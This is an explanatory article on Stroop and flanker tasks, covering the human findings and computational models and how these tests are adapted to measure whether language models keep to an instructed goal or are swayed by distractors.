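# Stroop and flanker tasks as tests of whether language models keep to a task goal

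## What Stroop and flanker tasks measure

The Stroop and flanker tasks are laboratory tests of selective attention, the ability to respond to one part of what is in view while another part suggests a different answer. In the Stroop task, a person sees the name of a colour printed in a different colour of ink and has to name the ink colour. In the flanker task, a person responds to the letter in the middle of a row and ignores the letters on either side. Almost everyone understands the instructions, but people are slower and make somewhat more mistakes when the part they should ignore points to the wrong answer. Psychologists have used the size of this effect for decades to study how people hold on to a goal. Researchers now give versions of both tasks to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text one small piece at a time. How to interpret a model's score depends a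 good deal on what causes the effect in people.

### The colour-word task

J. Ridley Stroop designed his task to compare how much ink colours interfere with reading words and how much words interfere with naming ink colours. For *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions* (1935), he printed the words red, blue, green, brown and purple in inks that never matched them, 100 words to a sheet. In the first experiment, 70 students read the words aloud and ignored the inks. They took 2.3 seconds longer per sheet than with the same words in black, an increase of 5.6 percent that Stroop did not consider reliable. In the second, 100 students named the inks instead. They took an average of 110.3 seconds per sheet, 74 percent longer than the 63.3 seconds they took to name 100 plain coloured squares. Both experiments used the same sheet of conflicting words, and only the instruction and the matching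 baseline differed.

Nearly all of this interference appeared as slower responses. The students were told to correct their mistakes as they went, and 59 percent of them left some uncorrected, on average 2.6 in 200 responses.

Stroop's experiments had no trials in which the word matched the ink color. Later versions usually show one item at a time and mix three types of trial. The irrelevant feature matches the correct answer on congruent trials, conflicts with it on incongruent trials, and isn't associated with any answer on neutral trials. In the flanker examples below, H and K call for a left press, and C and S call for a right press.

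| Trial type | Stroop task: name the ink | Flanker task: respond to the middle letter |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent | RED in red ink; answer "red" | HHHKHHH; answer left |
| Incongruent | GREEN in red ink; answer "red" | SSSKSSS; answer left |
| Neutral | XXXX in red ink; answer "red" | XXXKXXX; answer left |

Comparing the trial types gives three scores. The congruency effect is the loss of speed, accuracy or probability on incongruent trials compared with congruent ones. Interference is the loss on incongruent trials compared with neutral ones, and facilitation is the gain on congruent trials compared with neutral ones. Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, give figures from a picture version of the task. People named drawings of five animals, each with a word printed across the middle. They took 657 milliseconds in the neutral condition, 634 when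 the word named the animal in the picture and 781 when it named one of the other four. Interference was 124 milliseconds, facilitation was 23, and the congruency effect was the sum of the two, 147.

The same experiment included words such as "goat" and "donkey", which named animals that were never a correct answer. Those words still slowed people, but by 91 milliseconds instead of 124. Some of the interference therefore depends on whether the distractor could be the correct answer on another trial, so using distractors from outside the permitted answers makes the test milder.

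### Why words disturb colour naming so much more than the reverse

A prepotent response is the answer that training or habit favours when no instruction opposes it. For a literate adult looking at a printed word, that response is to read it. Stroop attributed the asymmetry between reading words and naming colours to training, because people have learned only to read words but may name, admire, reach for or avoid colours.

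A third experiment tested the idea by changing the training. Students named the ink colours of conflicting words 200 times a day for eight days. Their times fell by about a third, and the interference shrank but did not disappear. After the practice, ink colours also slowed the students' reading. They needed 34.8 seconds to read 50 words on the first test after practice and 22.0 seconds a day later, so one session of ordinary reading had largely reversed this effect.

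Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment that counts against the rival explanation that the word interferes with colour naming simply because people read it faster. People read a colour word in roughly 350 to 450 milliseconds and name a colour patch in 550 to 650. If this difference caused the interference, a colour shown early enough should interfere with reading. In the experiment, a colour shown 400 milliseconds before the word did not affect reading.

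A study by MacLeod and Dunbar challenges any simple split between "automatic" reading and "controlled" colour naming. Participants learned to call four arbitrary shapes by colour names. After 72 trials per shape, a conflicting ink colour interfered with naming the shape, but the shape did not affect naming the ink. Colour naming, the weaker task in Stroop's experiments, was now the stronger one. After 20 days and 2,520 trials per shape, the pattern had reversed, and shapes interfered with colour naming much more than colours interfered with shape naming. Whether a response is prepotent therefore depends on what it competes with and how much practice each response has had. Because language models are trained very differently from how people learn to read, a tester has to find out which answer is prepotent for the model before calling a trial a conflict.

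### Where the conflict in the flanker task comes from

Barbara Eriksen and Charles Eriksen introduced the flanker task in 1974. LaBerge, Brown and colleagues summarise the experiment in *Reducing the Effects of Adjacent Distractors by Narrowing Attention* (1991). Each display held seven letters in a row. Participants were told to respond only to the middle letter, moving a lever one way if it was C or S and the other way if it was H or K. When the letters were almost touching, 0.06 degrees of visual angle apart, people were about 80 milliseconds slower if the surrounding letters, called flankers, were assigned to the opposite response than if they were assigned to the same one. When the letters were one degree apart, about the width of a little finger at arm's length, the difference was about 20 milliseconds.

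In the flanker task, the link between the letter S and a lever comes from a rule the experimenter gave minutes earlier, not from a lifelong habit. The rule covers an S anywhere in the row, so a flanker interferes when the participant applies the rule to it instead of to the middle letter. The Stroop task requires a person to choose between reading a word and naming its ink colour, whereas the flanker task fixes the response rule and requires the person to choose the right letter. Forgetting the instructions also affects the two tasks differently. A person who forgets to name the ink will read the word, but a person who forgets which letters go with which lever will guess, and the flankers will have no effect. The flankers would determine the answer only if the person forgot to respond to the middle letter.

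The size of the flanker effect can also change while the instruction stays the same. LaBerge and colleagues had 24 students look for a digit 7 in the middle of one display before responding to the middle letter of the next. The more briefly the digit appeared, the more tightly the students had to focus on that spot, and the smaller the flanker effect became. It never exceeded about 20 milliseconds, at a spacing where the 1974 data would predict roughly 64. In the last experiment, which used slightly wider spacing, it nearly disappeared. The instruction about the target letter was the same throughout, so the changes in the effect cannot measure how well the students remembered it. The students also made few errors, pressing the wrong button on 4 to 6 percent of incongruent trials and about 3 percent of congruent ones.

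### Two pathways and a task signal

Cohen and colleagues implemented the training account of the Stroop task as a neural network small enough to follow by hand. One pathway runs from the ink colour to the spoken answers and another from the word to the same answers, each through a layer of intermediate units. They trained the network on word-reading examples ten times as often as on colour-naming examples, and never on examples where the word and ink colour conflicted. After training, the only difference between the pathways was that the word pathway had stronger connections.

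Left alone, such a network would favour the word on every conflicting trial. Two task units, one for "name the colour" and one for "read the word", prevent this. Each unit in the network adds up its inputs to a total *x* and passes on an activation of 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that is steep around zero and nearly flat far below it. Every intermediate unit has a bias of −4, which puts it on the flat part of the curve, where input makes little difference. Switching on a task unit adds 4 to the units in its own pathway, which moves them to the steep part. The task unit therefore makes its own pathway more responsive than the other, without providing any information about whether the answer is "red" or "green".

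Suppose the word GREEN appears in red ink and the task is to name the ink. In the trained network, the red ink adds 2.20 to its intermediate unit and the word adds 2.63 to its own. The task signal adds nothing to the word's unit, so that unit's total is 2.63 − 4 = −1.37 and its activation is 0.20. The links from the intermediate units to the answers are also stronger for words than for colours; this example uses illustrative strengths of 2 for words and 1 for colours. The support for "green" is then 0.41, while the support for "red" depends on how much of the task signal is present. The table follows one unit per pathway and leaves out noise, timing and the links that inhibit rival answers.

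| Task signal, as a share of full strength | Total input to the colour unit | Support for "red" | Support for "green" | Stronger answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.41 | "red" |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.41 | "red", narrowly |
| 0.25 | −0.80 | 0.31 | 0.41 | "green" |
| 0 | −1.80 | 0.14 | 0.41 | "green" |

The answer flips when the signal drops to about 0.35. A signal of 0.25 would still be enough for the network to get the colour right on a neutral trial, where nothing opposes the weak support for "red". It would also be right on a congruent trial, because the word and ink both support "red". The network would get only incongruent trials wrong, which is why the tasks include them.

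The published simulations measured response times rather than how often the conflicting word changed the answer. With the task signal at full strength, the conflicting word slowed the response but never determined it, much as in people. When Cohen and colleagues weakened the signal, responses took longer. Colour naming needed a stronger signal to reach a given speed against a conflicting word than against a barely practised shape name. The network also reproduced the regular human finding that interference (usually about 100 milliseconds) exceeds facilitation (20 to 50 milliseconds). Most of this difference comes from the S-shaped curve. The right answer is already near its maximum activation, so added input raises its activation less than an equal reduction lowers it. For example, a unit with a total input of 1.5 has an activation of 0.82; adding 1 to the input raises the activation by 0.11,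 and subtracting 1 lowers it by 0.20.

In the network, two tasks of about equal strength interfere with each other less than they do in people. The network also cannot strengthen the task signal after a difficult trial, as people may do. Cohen and colleagues assume that some other system has interpreted the instruction and switched on the right task unit. Still, the network gives a usable definition of goal maintenance, which is keeping the instructed task active enough to govern each response while other responses compete. In the network, this means keeping the task unit active enough to stop the stronger pathway from taking over. *An integrative theory of prefrontal cortex function* (2001) extends the idea to the brain, proposing that sustained activity in the prefrontal cortex represents the current goal and biases other regions towards the pathways the task needs.

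### A goal that arrives as text

A language model receives its goal as text, such as "name the ink colour, not the word". The instruction stays in the context, the stretch of text the model works from, along with the test items and the model's earlier answers. The model can draw on all of this text for each new piece of output. At item 200 it still has the exact instruction in its input, unless the surrounding software has cut or condensed the text. The model therefore doesn't have to maintain the goal from moment to moment, as the human account requires of a person relying on memory. The instruction's influence on the next answer can still weaken as other text accumulates and as habits from training favour other responses.

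A network can have an instruction in its input and act as if it were absent. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) trained an agent made of two networks that received identical inputs, including a cue naming the current task. They penalised one network for complexity. On the Stroop task, that simpler network learned to ignore both the cue and the ink and respond to the word, and the other network overrode it when the cue indicated colour naming. In a navigation task, the researchers switched the overriding network off. The agent then headed for its most frequent destination whatever the cue indicated, although it still received the cue. These were small networks built for the purpose, and the experiments don't show whether a large language model divides the work in a similar way. They do show that we can infer very little about whether an instruction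 controls the output from its presence in the input.

The network can also give the wrong answer while its goal is fully active. In the table's arithmetic, if the task signal stays at full strength but the word's link to the answer rises from 2 to 5, support for "green" is about 1.0 against 0.90 for "red", and the network answers incorrectly. An observer who saw only the answers could not tell this error from one caused by a weakened task signal. Psychologists use the term goal neglect when someone fails to act on an instruction that they understood and can still report. Identifying it takes more than a count of wrong answers.

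A congruency effect can arise even in a model with no task signal that could fade. In *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times*, Prabhakaran, Grasemann and colleagues (2025) modelled colour naming with two linked maps, one for colours and one for words, and no task units. They set the strength of the word input to balance speed against errors. The model named every colour correctly on congruent trials and 83.0 percent on incongruent ones. They interpret the errors as a consequence of keeping responses fast overall. Without any word input, the model scored 87.5 percent (14 of 16 colours), so most of its congruency effect came from matching words helping, and little from conflicting words interfering. Human response times show the opposite pattern, which is a weakness in the model as an account of people. The model is still a useful warning to testers, because it has a gap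 of 17 percentage points between congruent and incongruent trials even though it had no instruction to lose.

Suppose a language model names the ink color correctly on nearly every congruent trial but fails on half of the incongruent ones. What could we infer from such a large congruency effect about how well the model keeps to the instruction?

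## Separating a lost goal from a lost competition

That result alone would not show which of three failures had occurred. The model may have misunderstood the instruction in half of the conversations and read the words from the first item on. It may have understood the instruction, named the ink for the first half of the list, and then switched to reading the words. Or it may have kept the goal of naming the ink throughout, but interference from the word caused errors on about half of the incongruent trials.

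Only the model that slipped into reading shows goal neglect, since it had understood the instruction. Rewording the instruction may fix a misunderstanding, and repeating it may restore a lost goal, but neither should help much when a model has kept the right goal but a strong distractor overrides it.

The table lists the pattern of errors to expect from each failure.

| | Never understood the task | Lost the goal | Held the goal, but the distractor won |
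|---|---|---|---|
| First error | First incongruent trial | Usually after some correct answers | Any trial, including the first |
| Spread of errors | Nearly every incongruent trial | Runs | Scattered |
| Stronger distractor | Little change | Little change once the goal is gone | More errors |
| Greater distance from the instruction | Little change | More errors | Little change |
| Reminder of the instruction | Little change, unless it explains the task better | Fewer errors | Little change |

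A model that has switched from naming the colour to reading the word will read a weak distractor as readily as a strong one. A tester could therefore replace some of the distractors with colour words outside the permitted answers, which interfere less in people. Errors should drop if the word had been narrowly winning the competition with the colour, and stay about the same if the model had switched to reading.

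These patterns are less distinct when a goal is only partly lost. In the network that Cohen and colleagues built, a weakened task signal could still overcome a weak distractor but not a strong one. Errors from a weakened goal would be scattered and increase with the strength of the distractor, just as they do when a fully active goal loses the competition. The order of the errors can show a goal fading over a list only if the items share a conversation.

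### Checking which task the model is doing

Before concluding that a model lost its goal, researchers need to rule out that it misunderstood the task from the start. Hu and Lewis (2024) show how to check for this in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, using the n-back task, a common test of working memory. Letters appear one at a time, and the participant says whether each matches the letter *n* steps earlier. Gong and colleagues had already given the task to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Its performance fell sharply as *n* rose from 1 to 3, and they concluded that its working memory had a limit of about three items, similar to a person's. Hu and Lewis suspected that some models were doing a different task from the one in the instructions.

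Each model had to name the earlier letter it was comparing with the current one. After the letters F, K and B, a model doing the 2-back task compares B with F, while a model doing the 1-back task compares B with K. A wrong answer can show which task the model is actually doing. Each task had 50 sequences of 24 letters, with a complete worked example before every sequence.

All eight models were close to perfect on the 1-back task. On the 2-back task, Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 99 percent of the time, Gemma 2 27B 57 percent, GPT-3.5 Turbo 51 percent and Qwen 1.5 14B 9 percent. The Qwen model compared each letter with the one immediately before it throughout the sequence.

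Hu and Lewis then gave the models the 2-back instructions followed by ready-made sets of answers, one each for the 1-back, 2-back and 3-back tasks, and measured how much probability each model gave to each set. Qwen 1.5 14B favoured the 1-back answers even after a worked example of the 2-back task. Gemma 2 27B favoured the 2-back answers only with the worked example, and Llama 3.1 70B favoured them from the instructions alone. In a separate exercise, Qwen 1.5 14B received corrections after each of ten short practice sequences and never got two in a row right.

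Hu and Lewis conclude that this model failed to understand the task. It may instead have been unable to reliably find the letter two steps back and used the nearest one. When they had the models write out the most recent letters before each comparison, accuracy rose substantially, even in the weakest models. This format gives a more detailed explanation of the task, but it also makes the earlier letters easier to find, so the improvement is consistent with either account.

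Gemma 2 27B failed differently. It began with the 2-back task, but about halfway through the sequence its 1-back answers became more common than its 2-back answers. Its average score of 57 percent does not show this change. The drift resembles a lost goal, and Hu and Lewis traced part of it to the model's own mistakes. They replaced the early answers in the conversation with their own, and the more 1-back answers they inserted, the more the model went on to give, even though the 2-back instructions and the worked example were still in its input. Inserting correct 2-back answers influenced it less.

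The same thing could happen in a Stroop list. A model might lose one close competition, leave the wrong answer in the conversation and then imitate it on later items. A run of errors can therefore begin without the model losing the goal. A tester can check for this by replacing the model's earlier answers with correct ones and seeing whether the run still occurs.

All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, several generations ago. Current models may or may not drift in the same way, but the same method can test them. For a Stroop list, the tester can score every answer under both rules, naming the ink and reading the word, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to two prewritten answer lists, one for each rule. Neutral trials also help, because a model that correctly names the ink of XXXX has at least identified the task as naming inks. The tester can also ask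 the model to restate the rule, but only after the last item or in a copy of the conversation, because asking partway through would prompt the model with the goal again.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) took a similar precaution. It tested how fully models use the abilities they have, and excluded models that failed to understand a task. Most of the remaining models still did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old, came closest.

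### How psychologists separate the two in people

Even when a participant understands the task, we still have to tell a lost goal from a lost competition. Kane and Engle approached this problem in 2003 through working memory capacity, the ability to keep information in mind despite distraction. *Providing goal reminders eliminates the relationship between working memory capacity and Stroop errors* (Hood and Hutchison, 2021) summarises the experiments. In the important lists, 75 or 80 percent of the trials were congruent, meaning that reading the word gave the right answer. People who slipped into reading therefore got no sign of it until an incongruent trial. People with lower capacity made more errors on those trials than people with higher capacity, but the difference largely disappeared when most trials were incongruent. Kane and Engle's explanation was that every incongruent trial reminds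 people of the task.

Kane and Engle also argued that the two failures have different effects. People who have lost the goal tend to say the word before they notice any conflict, which produces errors. People who still have the goal have to resolve the conflict, which mostly slows their correct answers. The evidence on speed was weaker than the evidence on errors, because it showed a clear link to working-memory capacity only when they combined their experiments. A tester who scores a language model only on its answers cannot use this difference, because both failures then count as errors.

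In *Goal-neglect links Stroop interference with working memory capacity*, Morey, Elliott and colleagues (2012) likewise attribute the connection mainly to differences in how actively people maintain a goal. But lists with different shares of congruent trials also differ in other ways, such as how often a given word appears in its own colour and how quickly people settle into a steady pace of responding. A more direct test keeps the list the same and makes the goal easier to keep in mind.

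De Jong, Berendsen and Cools (1999), in *Goal neglect and inhibitory limitations*, separated a lost goal from a lost competition by changing the pace of the task. They reasoned that if people's ability to suppress a distractor is limited, interference should remain even when they are fully focused. If interference largely disappears under conditions that help them focus, they had the ability but weren't using it consistently. Their 24 students saw the Dutch word for "high" or "low" above or below a row of plus signs and responded to its position, ignoring its meaning. With a two-second pause after each response, people were 47 milliseconds slower on incongruent trials than on congruent ones. With a pause of only 0.2 seconds, the difference fell to 11 milliseconds, too small to distinguish from zero. The group with the shorter pause made errors on 3.8 percent of both congruent and incongruent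 trials.

Goal reminders are easier to adapt for a language model. Hood and Hutchison measured capacity by having students memorise letters while solving simple arithmetic problems. The students then did a Stroop task with 75 percent congruent trials. One group stopped every 12 trials to say aloud that they should name the colour and not the word. Another stopped equally often to say something irrelevant about their psychology course, and a control group just rested every 60 trials.

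In the control group, capacity and Stroop errors correlated at −0.325, so people with lower capacity tended to make more errors. With reminders, the correlation was 0.066, which is not reliably different from zero. The correlation in the group with irrelevant statements fell between these two and did not differ reliably from either, so the frequent breaks may have contributed to the weaker correlation with reminders. The reminders did not lower the average number of errors.

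In *Once Established, Goal Reminders Provide Long-Lasting and Cumulative Benefits*, Hood, Charbonneau and Hutchison (2022) therefore spaced the statements 24 trials apart and lengthened the task from 216 to 384 trials. They also made 75 percent of the trials in every block of 12 congruent. In one experiment everyone said both kinds of statement at different times, and in the other each person said only one kind. The table gives the correlation between capacity and Stroop errors in all three experiments.

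| Experiment | Participants | With goal reminders | With irrelevant statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hood and Hutchison | 210, including the control group | 0.066 | −0.170 |
| Hood and colleagues, both kinds of statement | 104 | −0.303 | −0.416 |
| Hood and colleagues, one kind per person | 199 | −0.045 | −0.401 |

When people said both kinds of statement, the reminders made no reliable difference. Hood and colleagues suspected that the irrelevant statements had led people to disregard the reminders too, and the other experiment supports this. There, each person said only one kind of statement, and reminders removed the link with capacity and reduced errors overall. The reduction came entirely from incongruent trials, since people made almost no errors on congruent ones. Reminders had no reliable benefit over the first 24 trials, but among people with low capacity, errors kept falling until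 about the fifth reminder and then stayed low. Hood and colleagues excluded one participant from these results for not following the instructions, because that person had named the word on every trial.

The benefit looks smaller in Welhaf, Valdez and colleagues' *Can Goal Reminders Reduce the Stroop Effect in Older Adults?* (2025). They gave a task of the same length to 80 younger adults (average age 19) and 78 older adults (average age 73). Half of each group said the reminder every 24 trials and half said an irrelevant sentence. Among the older adults, the congruency effect was 239 milliseconds with reminders and 251 without, about 5 percent smaller. The younger adults showed no reliable benefit in speed, but the benefit did not differ reliably between the age groups either.

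The experiments also gave different results for how long a reminder's effect lasts. Welhaf and colleagues found fewer errors mainly in the first 12 trials after a reminder, whereas in Hood and colleagues' successful experiment the advantage was larger later in the 24-trial block. There is good evidence that people sometimes lose the goal, but a reminder doesn't reliably restore it completely.

### Turning the reminder into a test for models

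To use the same method on a language model, a tester runs the list twice in separate conversations. The tester puts a short restatement of the instruction before every item in one conversation, and an irrelevant sentence of the same length before every item in the other to control for the extra text and the interruption. Separate conversations prevent the irrelevant sentences from weakening the reminders, as they may have done in people. The reminder has to precede congruent items as well as incongruent ones, because otherwise it would signal that a conflict is coming.

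Let *g* be the probability that the goal is governing the model's answer on an incongruent trial, and let *r* be the probability that the model answers correctly when it is. If the model always gives the distractor after losing the goal, then

accuracy without the reminder = *g* × *r*

Suppose the reminder restores the goal completely and changes nothing else. Then *g* becomes 1, accuracy with the reminder equals *r*, and

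*g* = accuracy without the reminder ÷ accuracy with the reminder

If a hypothetical model gets 55 percent of incongruent trials right without the reminder and 85 percent right with it, *r* is 0.85 and *g* is 0.55 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.65. In 100 trials without the reminder, the model would lose the goal on about 35 and get all of them wrong. It would hold the goal on the other 65 but lose the competition to the distractor on about 10 of them. Roughly 35 of its 45 errors would come from a lost goal. If a second model also scored 55 percent without the reminder but only 56 percent with it, its *g* would be about 0.98, and nearly all its errors would come from lost competitions.

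The estimate needs a fair number of trials. With 200 independent incongruent trials in each condition, the 95 percent interval around an estimate of 0.65 is about 0.56 to 0.74. If errors come in runs, the trials are not independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

The same calculation, applied to the error rates that Welhaf and colleagues report, gives a *g* of 0.995 for the younger adults, who got 92.9 percent of incongruent trials right without reminders and 93.4 percent with them. It gives 1.001 for the older adults, which is impossible for a probability and shows how easily noise can hide a small effect. These figures probably overstate how well people held the goal, because a reminder every 24 trials may not have kept *g* at 1.

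An imperfect reminder distorts the result for a language model in the same direction. If the reminder in the invented example raised *g* only to 0.9, the true *r* would be 0.94 and the true *g* without the reminder would be 0.58 instead of 0.65. If the model ignored the reminder, the ratio would be 1, the same as if the model never lost the goal. Before interpreting a ratio near 1, a tester should confirm that the reminder can change the model's behaviour, for example by checking that it restores colour naming after a series of inserted word-reading answers.

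The calculation also fails if a model that has lost the goal sometimes gets the answer right. In the flanker task, a model that forgets which letters go with which response may guess. If *c* is its accuracy in that state, the formula becomes

*g* = (accuracy without the reminder − *c*) ÷ (accuracy with the reminder − *c*)

With four equally likely answers, *c* is 0.25, and the invented example gives 0.30 ÷ 0.60, or 0.5. The wrong answers help to show which formula to use. If nearly all are intrusion errors, in which the model names the distractor, *c* is probably close to zero. A wide mixture of wrong answers suggests guessing.

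The hardest assumption to defend is that the reminder does not change *r*. Repeating an instruction may give it more weight, so that the model wins competitions it would have lost even with the goal in place. The calculation would then count those lost competitions as lost goals and underestimate *g*. A reminder that clears up a misunderstanding has the same effect. The first item of each conversation provides a partial check, because the model has just received the original instruction and has had little opportunity to lose the goal. If the reminder improves accuracy on incongruent first items as much as on later ones, it is probably making the instruction clearer or more forceful. Each conversation has only one first item, so this check requires many short conversations in addition to the long lists.

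## Building the conflict in text

The reminder test is informative only if the instruction and the distractor call for different answers and the distractor has some influence on the model. Printing a colour word in the wrong ink meets both conditions for a literate person. But a text-only model receives its input as tokens (words, parts of words and symbols), which don't show ink colour. Anyone adapting the Stroop task therefore has to state the ink colour in words, then check that the printed colour word still competes with it.

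The simplest way to present a Stroop task in text is to state the ink colour in words. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, used sentences such as "The word 'RED' is printed in red ink" and had models choose between two numbered colours. This was one of several comparison tasks in their study of logical reasoning.

The rest of the prompt can spoil an item like this. In *Boundaries of executive functions in large language models*, Zhang, Qiu and Zhao gave a similar task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, using descriptions of coloured Chinese characters. They labelled the items as congruent, incongruent or neutral in the instructions. They also asked the model to imitate human responses, including hesitation and errors, and to state a response time in milliseconds. GPT-4o's stated times were 89 milliseconds longer on incongruent trials than on congruent ones, compared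 with a measured difference of 52 milliseconds in people. But GPT-4o made up its times as part of its answer, so it could have portrayed a Stroop effect even if the words never influenced which colour it chose.

### Written colour labels

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest text version so far. The researchers tested 54 open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published, ranging from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. Each Stroop item paired a colour word with a written colour label, and the model had to name the label and ignore the word. The researchers took the order of the trials from three participants in an earlier human study and compared the models with 521 people from that study.

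| | 54 models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on congruent trials | 92.6% | 97.6% |
| Correct on incongruent trials | 55.5% | 92.5% |
| Congruency effect, in percentage points | 37.1 | 5.1 |
| Incongruent trials answered with the word | 37.6% | 4.2% |

On incongruent trials, about 84 percent of the models' mistakes were intrusion errors, compared with 56 percent of people's. Most of the models' wrong answers were therefore not random colours.

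The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, none of which wrote out reasoning first, did much better. Their congruency effect averaged 4.3 percentage points more than people's, with a 95 percent interval from −3.1 to 14.2, and only three of the nine had a larger effect than the human average. Their intrusion rate was 8.9 points above the human rate, compared with 33.4 points for the whole set of models. Nine models are too few to establish a trend, and Hou and colleagues found no reliable relationship between size and the congruency effect across all 54. They tested no closed models, which excludes the leading commercial systems.

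The written version may not still be a Stroop task. The original relies on people having practised reading far more than naming colours. In the written version, the model has to read both the word and the label, and a correct answer repeats one of them. A model's training doesn't guarantee that it favours the one presented as the word.

A model that repeated one of the two colours at random would get every congruent item right. It would get half the incongruent items right and make an intrusion error on the other half. The models' averages of 55.5 percent correct and 37.6 percent intrusions are not far from this, but they could equally come from a mixture of models that nearly always name the label and models that nearly always name the word.

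A tester can borrow Stroop's own comparison by presenting the same items with the opposite instruction, to name the word and ignore the label. If models do much better with that instruction, the word is the prepotent response and the analogy with Stroop holds. If both directions are equally hard, the difficulty is in choosing between two similar words, which is closer to the flanker task. CogBattery's results are good evidence that a conflicting colour word misleads many open-weight models. But because it includes only the label-naming direction, they are weak evidence that a reading habit is responsible.

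### Rows of arrows and letters

A flanker task looks easier to put into text, because letters and arrows are already characters. CogBattery gave models a row of typed arrows, and they answered LEFT or RIGHT for the one in the centre. Conflicting neighbours raised the models' error rate by 12.5 percentage points and that of 519 people by 5.9 points. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 13.7 points, so the models may not have been more distractible than people.

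That average of 12.5 points combines severe interference in some models with a failure to do the task in others. Only 18 of the 54 models did reliably better than chance on congruent rows, where every arrow points the same way. Those 18 had an average congruency effect of about 38 points, far above the human figure, so the other 36 must have averaged about zero. A model that always answers LEFT, for example, has no congruency effect because it gets half of the congruent rows and half of the incongruent rows right.

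Choosing models by their congruent scores could exaggerate the effect, because the effect is calculated partly from those scores. But Hou and colleagues found similar differences when they selected models on one set of trials and measured the effect on another. They also point out that a model can pass the congruent check by responding to the flankers or, in the Stroop task, by reading the word. Passing therefore does not show that the model understood which item to respond to.

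De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, used letters instead. Each prompt contained a row of 5 to 11 letters, and the model had to reply A if the middle letter was X or C, and L if it was V or B. In BBCBB, for example, the correct answer is A, but the flankers are assigned to L. The researchers wrote 30 versions of the prompt with different phrasing and layout, and averaged the results so that the outcome wouldn't depend on any one wording.

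The six main models were the smaller and larger versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, all from 2024. They answered correctly on 40 to 60 percent of incongruent trials, while people in published studies scored 93 to 96 percent. Even when a model was right, it gave the correct answer a lower probability on incongruent trials than on congruent ones. De Langis and colleagues also compared two models with reasoning versions, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

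With only two possible answers, a score near 50 percent looks like guessing. The congruent scores show that it was not. Let *C* be accuracy on congruent trials and *I* accuracy on incongruent trials, and let *s* be the share of trials on which the model responds to the middle letter. Suppose it responds to a flanker on all the others, and applies the letter rule equally well to either. On an incongruent trial, a model that responds to a flanker is right only if it also misapplies the rule, so

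*I* = *s* × *C* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *C*)

which gives

*s* = (*I* + *C* − 1) ÷ (2*C* − 1)

| Model | Congruent accuracy | Incongruent accuracy | Estimated *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.4% | 47.1% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning version | 97.7% | 91.0% | 93% |
| Qwen 32B | 91.7% | 63.8% | 67% |
| Qwen 32B with reasoning | 99.4% | 98.5% | 99% |

By this estimate, Llama 3.1 8B matched letters to the correct replies but based its reply on a flanker in about half of the trials. Picking a letter at random from the row of five would have been worse, because it would select the middle letter only 20 percent of the time.

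These errors are unlikely to come from a goal that faded over time, because each row appeared directly after the instructions. The flankers may have interfered, or the models may have had trouble finding the middle of the row. A person sees at once which letter is in the middle, but a model may have to count. The benefit of reasoning fits the second explanation, since written steps let a model work out the position. One piece of written reasoning included the possibility that the middle letter was just "the third in the sequence". The reasoning was also no shorter on congruent rows, where the position makes no difference, and it often ran to hundreds of tokens or more.

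A tester can separate the two explanations by asking for the middle letter itself, using rows in which every letter is different. A model that fails has trouble locating the middle letter, regardless of which response is assigned to the flankers. Putting brackets around the target, as in BB[C]BB, removes the need to count. If models respond correctly to a bracketed letter among irrelevant ones but still show the congruency effect, interference becomes the better explanation.

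### Familiar words with temporary meanings

The colour-label and flanker tests depend on the assumption that the distractor is hard to resist. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) measured how strongly each model favoured the distractor before any instruction opposed it. In one item, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model has to complete a sentence with a word related to "doctor" according to the glossary. The correct answer is "forest" and the distractor is "hospital".

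The neutral version replaces "doctor" with a word with few associations, such as "class", in both the definition and the question. Everything else stays the same, including the two answers. If a model uses "hospital" more often than "forest", that preference affects both versions and largely cancels out when Wang compares them.

The comparison uses the log-probability margin, which is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the distractor. For Gemma 2 2B Instruct, a small Google model, the margin was 8.0 with "doctor" and averaged 16.6 across six neutral words. The familiar meaning of "doctor" reduced the margin by 8.6. A margin of 8.0 still makes "forest" about 3,000 times as likely as "hospital", so a test that only checked which of the two words was more likely would have missed the effect. The margin also ignores all other replies, including "tree", which would be a reasonable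 answer under the glossary.

Wang built 176 items of four kinds and presented each in four wordings to 11 open-weight models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, all several generations old. The third column of the table gives the average reduction in the margin compared with the neutral version. The last column shows how much that reduction grew for each additional unit of the model's preference for the distractor, measured with no redefinition in the prompt.

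| Kind of redefinition | Example, with distractor | Interference | Increase per unit of prior preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite meaning (80 items) | "small" means "big"; tiny | 1.16 | 0.026 |
| Arbitrary meaning (36) | "doctor" means "forest"; hospital | 3.97 | 0.202 |
| Another existing meaning or name (30) | "jaguar" means "car"; animal | 2.66 | 0.150 |
| Technical meaning (30) | "thread" means "process"; sewing | 2.54 | 0.185 |

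Average interference ranged from 1.31 in the least affected model to 2.71 in the most affected. An interference of 3.97 means that the familiar word cut the odds of the correct answer over the distractor by a factor of about 53. For opposite meanings, the factor was about 3. Interference also depended heavily on wording, averaging 3.15 when Wang presented the definition as the rule of a game and 1.75 when it came from a technical document.

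To measure the models' prior preferences, Wang had them complete phrases such as "a word related to doctor is" without any definition. The analysis adjusted for word frequency, number of tokens, wording, model size and several other factors. Across all items, each extra unit of preference for the distractor was associated with 0.114 more units of interference. We would expect a figure close to 1 if the models had ignored the definitions, because the whole preference would carry over, and close to 0 if they had set the familiar meaning aside completely. The figures of 0.15 to 0.20 for three kinds of item suggest that the definitions removed most of the old preference but left 15 to 20% of it.

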